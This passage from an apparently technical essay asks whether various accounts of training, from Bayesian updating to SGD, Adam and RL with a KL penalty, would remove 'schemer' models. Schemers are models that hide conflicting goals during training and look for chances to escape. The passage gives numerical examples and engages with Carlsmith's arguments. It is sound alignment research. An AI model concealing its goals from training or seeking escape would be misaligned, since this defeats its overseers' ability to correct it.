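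Even if the reply is right, this weaker property doesn't protect against a schemer whose predictions are only very slightly worse. If δ is 10^-9, a learner that stayed with B for ten billion examples would lose only 10 nats in total compared with A. Bayes' rule can lose up to 13.8 nats compared with A if A's prior probability is one in a million. A guarantee about total prediction error can therefore hold even if training never moves from B to A.

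The sceptical participant preferred to think of SGD as selecting the single most probable hypothesis. On that view, the number of possible schemers hardly matters. If 2^50 possible schemers were each slightly less probable than one non-schemer, SGD would select the non-schemer, while a random draw from the posterior would almost certainly be a schemer. The counting argument therefore depends on SGD behaving like random sampling, but the simplicity argument can also work if SGD selects the most probable hypothesis.

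### One case under five kinds of training

Suppose schemers have R = 10^6 times as much volume as non-schemers, and scheming raises the loss by δ = 10^-9 nats per example. The table shows what different accounts of training predict in this case.

| Account of training | What A needs in order to prevail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian updating | More than 1.4 × 10^10 examples | A prevails in a long pretraining run |
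| SGD in equilibrium | A temperature below 7 × 10^-11 nats | Depends on the optimiser and its settings |
| A continuous downhill path from B to A | Enough time, and little noise | Plain SGD is too slow and Adam too noisy in the example below |
| Separate basins, fixed early | A favourable start or early slope | The final δ has almost no effect |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | A penalty strength β below 7 × 10^-11 | The odds stay almost where they started |

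If each token counts as an example, a pretraining run of 10^12 tokens provides 1,000 nats of evidence for A, far more than the 13.8 needed. A reinforcement learning run of a million episodes provides only 0.001 nats, so even a perfect Bayesian would favour B almost a million to one. The reinforcement learning figure matters because a model may become a schemer only after pretraining. Carlsmith describes Hubinger as comparatively optimistic about avoiding scheming during language model pretraining.

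For SGD in equilibrium, the measurements on GPT-2-small implied an effective sample size of about 460 million tokens at the best final learning rate. At that size, A's advantage multiplies its odds by only 1.6, and B remains favoured by about 630,000 to one however long training continues. In the earlier example of plain SGD with a billion parameters, the effective sample size was 2 × 10^15, and A would be overwhelmingly favoured. The two cases differ in model, optimiser and assumed gradient noise, so general statements about "SGD" can't settle which is favoured.

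In the same billion-parameter example, with a learning rate of 10^-3 and a batch size of 1,000, suppose the continuous path has length one in parameter space and leads steadily downhill from B to A. The slope is then 10^-9. Plain SGD moves only 10^-12 along the path per step, so it would need a trillion steps to reach A, though the noise would hardly disturb it. Adam's rescaling makes this a million times faster, so a million steps would be enough, but by then the noise has scattered different runs about as far as the slope has moved them. At Adam's temperature of 5 × 10^-10, a volume ratio of a million can also outweigh any loss difference below 7 × 10^-9 if the noise has time to explore that volume. So even a steady downhill path doesn't guarantee that training will remove a schemer whose extra loss is this small.

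If a ridge of 10^-3 nats separates the two basins, crossing it within a million steps requires a temperature so high that A's advantage can multiply the odds by at most about 1.00001. The outcome then depends on which basin the model enters first. Carlsmith raises the possibility that a schemer-like goal would persist, despite its disadvantage, if a model acquired it early enough. But early training may favour A. Before a model understands that it is in training, it has no reason to hide a conflicting goal, so training penalises that goal whenever it reduces reward. The loss difference at that stage could be far larger than 10^-9.

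In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Carlsmith notes that two of his arguments for scheming concern the path SGD takes. In one, a model acquires a long-term goal for unrelated reasons and starts to scheme once it understands its training. In the other, turning an existing model into a schemer is the nearest change that brings its reward close to the maximum. The variety of schemer-like goals still matters here, because it makes it more likely that one of them lies near the path. But neither argument depends on SGD resembling Bayes' rule, so evidence against that resemblance doesn't weaken either of them.

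The fifth account concerns reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If scheming reduces the average reward by 10^-9, the log-odds at the optimum shift by only 2 × 10^-8 for β = 0.05 and 10^-6 for β = 0.001, regardless of the number of episodes. Without the penalty, this limit would disappear, but the rewards would still be noisy. Even if the episodes were split equally between the two kinds of behaviour, and other causes gave the reward a standard deviation of 0.5, it would take about 10^18 episodes for the drift towards A to exceed the noise.

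The ceiling can also keep scheming rare. If the pretrained model schemes in one episode in a million, the penalty will keep the rate about that low unless scheming earns noticeably more reward. The number of goals that could motivate scheming matters here only if it affects how often the pretrained model schemes.

### What each side has to establish

Anyone who argues that training selects against scheming because it takes extra computation has to show that schemers have a higher average loss, after allowing for any benefit from simpler goals. The difference must also appear at a stage of training with enough examples to act on it, and there must be reason to think that training can turn a schemer into a non-schemer, or that it favours the non-schemer before their training paths diverge. The 0.1% of computation that Carlsmith estimates for scheming would be large enough under several accounts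 if schemers used it on typical inputs, but it might not be if they rarely need to reason about scheming.

Anyone who relies on the number of schemers has to show that R is large as a ratio of volumes. A list of describable goals isn't enough, because a goal has no fixed volume until one specifies how a network represents it. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that the space of goals needs a measure and that "count" is a loose approximation. The measure also has to include the rest of the model. Suppose the variety of goals gives schemers 2^50 times as much volume as A, but the machinery for recognising training and spotting opportunities to escape requires fixing 100 more bits than A does. Schemers would then have only 2^-50 times A's volume. Carlsmith notes that such reasoning by a model may require extra parameters.

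Which volume matters also depends on how training works. If training reaches equilibrium, it is the volume of low-loss parameters around each solution, but if training settles into separate basins, it is the volume of starting points that lead to each solution. A ratio between solutions measured with one kind of volume can't simply be used in place of the other.

A large R may also weaken the motive for scheming. Schemers gain volume because their final goals can vary without affecting their behaviour in training, and therefore without affecting the loss. But this means the loss does nothing to keep a schemer's goal fixed. Carlsmith, who first heard of this problem from Katja Grace, suggests that such a goal might "float around" under other influences in training. A model that expected this would have less reason to behave well to protect its present goal.
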